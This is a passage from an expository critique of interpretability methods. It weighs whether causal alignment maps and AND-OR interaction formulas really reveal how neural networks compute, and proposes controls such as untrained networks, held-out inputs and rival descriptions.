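In one of their experiments, a network had to decide whether the statements "list 1 equals list 2" and "list 3 equals list 4" have the same truth value. One proposed algorithm had an inner node that copied the first list, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the non-linear map got over 99% of them right, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get above 55% even on the training swaps. Under the theorem, a successful alignment doesn't guarantee that the network uses the proposed algorithm, but some false alignments are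 still hard to find in practice.

### Untrained networks and new names

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so alignment with networks that can't is a separate finding. On the task with p, q and r, non-linear maps often scored above 80% on networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia, a family of small language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner node, which records whether the first or second person named is the giver. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map reached nearly 100% at every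 stage, including before training. The success of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

The researchers then fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, without making the map any less flexible. The alignment with the untrained model failed, but with the trained model the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map fairly well. The earlier success with random weights had apparently depended on testing the map on the same names used to fit it.

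This objection applies less to most interventions on AND-OR structure in image networks and toy models. Rajaram and colleagues cut connections between identified units, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved activations directly from one set of units to another. Neither experiment used a trained map that could do the computation itself. But testing only units or linear directions assumes that features take this form, so a test may fail only because the network encodes them differently. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing how complex a map may be.

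### Whether the same interactions recur

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang raised a similar doubt about their own work on interactions, which they acknowledged might be "just a mathematical game without clear meanings". They reasoned that if interactions are real patterns, the same ones should appear in different inputs and in different networks trained for the same task.

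To compare inputs, they built a dictionary of the interactions that were most often strong in inputs of one category. A dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong interactions in an input. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 50 faces with glasses from the CelebA dataset and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a dataset of three-dimensional objects. People had divided each face or motorbike into nine parts. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the strong interactions for faces and 68.7% for motorbikes.

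Nine variables allow about a thousand possible AND and OR interactions, so 100 chosen at random would cover about a tenth of the strong ones. The dictionaries cover far more, but a dictionary of 100 also has room for all nine single parts and all 36 pairs, with each pair as both an AND and an OR, since these make only 81 entries. If most strong interactions involve one or two parts, a dictionary could cover them without containing any distinctive combination. A fairer comparison would use a dictionary of the same size filled with small sets. As described, the test also measures coverage on the same images that supplied the dictionary, and testing on new images would better show how well it generalises.

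Li and Zhang also compared networks with different starting weights or designs. The share of one network's strong interactions that were also strong in the other rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as they restricted the first network's list to stronger interactions. For random lists of the same length, the share was usually below 0.05. But the random lists came from all possible sets, and only 45 of the 512 possible subsets of nine variables have one or two members. If strong interactions in both networks tend to involve few variables, they can overlap more than random lists do, even if the networks often differ in which small sets are strong. Random lists of the same length and with the same mix of set sizes would remove this advantage.

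For tabular data, Ren and colleagues had used a measure that takes the strength of each effect into account. They trained pairs of networks with the same design from different starting weights and computed

J = Σ min(|w|, |w′|) / Σ max(|w|, |w′|),

where w and w′ are the effects of the same set of variables in the two networks. A value of 1 means that all effects have the same size in both. For five-layer networks with ordinary training, J ranged from 0.25 to 0.40 across three datasets. If the effects in both networks have the same total size, this means that between 40% and 57% of it overlaps. Adversarial training raised J to between 0.45 and 0.63. Since the measure ignores signs, two networks can score well even if a combination raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other.

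The networks in a pair had learned the same task from the same data, yet about half of the total effect did not overlap. Two networks can agree on real inputs and differ on masked ones, so this isn't necessarily an error in the method. Training limits their behaviour on masked inputs only indirectly, and all but one of the 1,024 versions of the input in a typical analysis are masked.

Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of language models, Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt and studied the next word to which both gave the highest probability. An AND interaction counted as shared if it was strong in both models and had the same sign. Interactions of one or two variables were shared most, and those of eight or more were too few for firm conclusions. Agreement on single variables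 shows that the models respond to the same words, while agreement on pairs is better evidence that they combine words in the same way.

Li and Zhang's best evidence comes from training conditions under which patterns should not recur. They trained a network to locate a person indoors from wireless signals, then trained others with some labels randomised or with noise added to the signals. As the noise increased, a dictionary covered fewer of the strong interactions, and the same interaction pushed less consistently towards or away from a class. The effects still added up exactly to the outputs, so the exact match, unlike recurrence, doesn't depend on what there was to learn.

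They also trained networks to tell birds from background on a task with a shortcut, where every bird was blue and every background red. In these networks, interactions among several patches made up a smaller share of the total effect than in networks trained on the original pictures, as one would expect if colour alone was enough.

Consistency is harder to judge. Across inputs of one category, an interaction usually had the same sign in more than 80% of the cases where it was strong. But an interaction that appears in just one input always scores 100%, and one with random signs scores 75% on average if it appears in two inputs and 62% if it appears in ten. The score is therefore most informative for frequent interactions. Li and Zhang conclude that it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network.

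### The drop for large combinations

If a network recognises an object by requiring many parts to appear together, interactions among many variables should carry over to new photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting a set of small photographs in half and training a VGG-16 network on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if the second also had it, with the same sign. Over 70% of the total effect of single variables was generalisable, compared with 32.75% for combinations of six. Positive effects generalised better than negative ones (42.7% against 31.6%).

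About two-thirds of the effect of six-block combinations was thus specific to one training set. This counts against the idea that VGG-16 recognises most objects through large, strict ANDs over image blocks. It fits better with a classifier that adds up the effects of single blocks and small combinations, which Brendel and Bethge's patch experiments also suggest for VGG-16.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because chance produces more agreement at first order than at sixth. With ten blocks, there are only ten single variables, and if all ten have strong effects in both networks, about half will have the same sign by chance. But there are 210 sets of six, so if each network has ten strong sixth-order ANDs in random places, only about one in 42 will match in both place and sign. A third of the effect recurring at sixth order may therefore be further above chance than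 70% at first order, and some large combinations may be real regularities. Small errors in the outputs also affect large combinations more, which makes them look less shared than they are.

A large interaction doesn't have to come from a strict AND either. Consider a detector that outputs 1 if at least three of six parts are present, and 0 otherwise. Its AND interactions are as follows:

| Parts in the set | Number of sets | Effect of each |
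|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | −3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | −10 |

The strongest interaction involves all six parts, although the detector never needs more than three. A single threshold node can describe this detector, but the formula needs 42 terms if it uses only ANDs. If two networks contain the same detector, the sixth-order interaction should appear in both. The low agreement at sixth order therefore weakens the case for large detectors of image blocks, whether tolerant or strict. It is weaker evidence about parts smaller than a block, because masking a block removes all the parts in it at once.

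### Choices that change the formula

The baseline value determines what it means for a variable to be absent. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs that are both equal to 2. If masking replaces an input with 0, the formula has one term, an AND of the two inputs with an effect of 4. If masking replaces an input with 1, the formula has a constant of 1, an effect of 1 for each input, and an AND effect of 1. Each formula matches every masked output for its baseline, but they describe the same network differently, as a pure AND with a baseline of 0 and as mostly separate contributions with a baseline of 1.

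Ren and colleagues used this freedom to make formulas shorter. Their program started each variable's baseline at its average value, then adjusted it by up to a tenth of the variable's standard deviation to reduce the total size of the effects. The adjusted baselines generally gave fewer strong effects. The limit keeps the change small, but the final formula is short partly because the program searched for baselines that make it short. A comparison with an untrained network would have to allow the same search for both networks.

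Other kinds of data represent a missing part differently. In a point cloud of a motorbike, masking a wheel can move its points to the centre of the object. The network might then process the cluster as a new part instead of a missing one, and the formula would include the cluster's effect on the output.

How the input is divided into variables matters as much. In the earlier function of three inputs, which combined "1 and 2" with "2 or 3", treating inputs 2 and 3 as one variable turns the OR into a single-variable effect, and merging inputs 1 and 2 does the same to the AND. The order of an interaction therefore depends on the choice of variables, so a claim that a network uses mostly low-order interactions is incomplete without the size of those variables.

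Computing time influenced this choice in the tests on photographs. Masking every combination of 25 image blocks would take over 33 million runs of the network for each photograph. Zhang and colleagues therefore joined neighbouring blocks into 13 variables to check the conditions under which they expect short formulas.

The split between ANDs and ORs adds a further choice, and preferring the shortest formula doesn't always settle it. Take a detector that outputs 1 if at least two of three parts are present. All of these formulas reproduce it exactly:

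| Formula | Terms | Total size of effects |
|---|---|---|
| (1 and 2) + (1 and 3) + (2 and 3) − 2 · (1 and 2 and 3) | 4 | 5 |
| (1 or 2) + (1 or 3) + (2 or 3) − 2 · (1 or 2 or 3) | 4 | 5 |
| 1 + 2 + 3 − (1 or 2 or 3) − (1 and 2 and 3) | 5 | 5 |

No combination of ANDs and ORs has a smaller total size, so a program that minimises total size could return any of these formulas or a mixture of them. A reader would conclude from the first that the network detects pairs that occur together, but from the second that it treats the parts as alternatives. One would expect tolerant detectors of this kind in a network that recognises partly hidden objects, so the ambiguity may be common in practice.

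### Controls for a claim about AND-OR structure

An untrained copy of the network is the simplest control. Researchers would give it the same inputs, masks, baselines and number of terms as the trained network, then compare how well the graph fits each network and how often interactions recur. The part graphs on VGG-16 need the same control. A network trained on random labels is a useful second control, because it is fully trained but its labels gave it no common patterns to learn.

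Comparing AND-OR terms with other descriptions of the same size would show whether they have any advantage. For ten variables, a formula with a term for each variable and each pair has 55 terms. ORs of pairs add nothing, since "1 or 2" equals 1 plus 2 minus "1 and 2". If these 55 terms fitted the outputs almost as well as the best 100 AND-OR terms, the larger combinations would contribute little to the fit. Another description could use thresholds, such as "at least three of these six". If it needed far fewer numbers for the same accuracy, that would be evidence for detectors that tolerate missing parts over strict ANDs and ORs.

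Testing inner nodes requires intervening inside the network. In the earlier example, the interactions {3, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6}, each with an effect of 2, shared a node for variables 5 and 6. If the network computes this node once and uses it twice, replacing its activations with those from an input without variable 5 should lower the output by 4. If the network detects the two combinations separately, intervening at either of two places should lower the output by 2. The researchers would have to choose the kind of alignment map beforehand, fit it on some inputs and test it on others. They should also try it on an untrained network and with a rival graph, since a map that succeeds there too is probably computing the node values itself rather than finding them in the network.

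An AND-OR graph is compact because it assumes that alternatives for different parts combine freely, and researchers can test this assumption by predicting the network's responses to combinations they did not use to fit the graph. For the earlier graph with 24 configurations, they could estimate the scores from the network's responses to 12 configurations that include each alternative at least once, then predict its responses to the other 12. For a car, they might fit the graph to pictures of spoked wheels with clear windows and plain wheels with tinted windows, then predict the response to spoked wheels with tinted windows. A list of memorised examples would not include that car, but a sum of separate clues might predict the response just as well as the graph, so the test should also include cars with the same parts in the wrong places.
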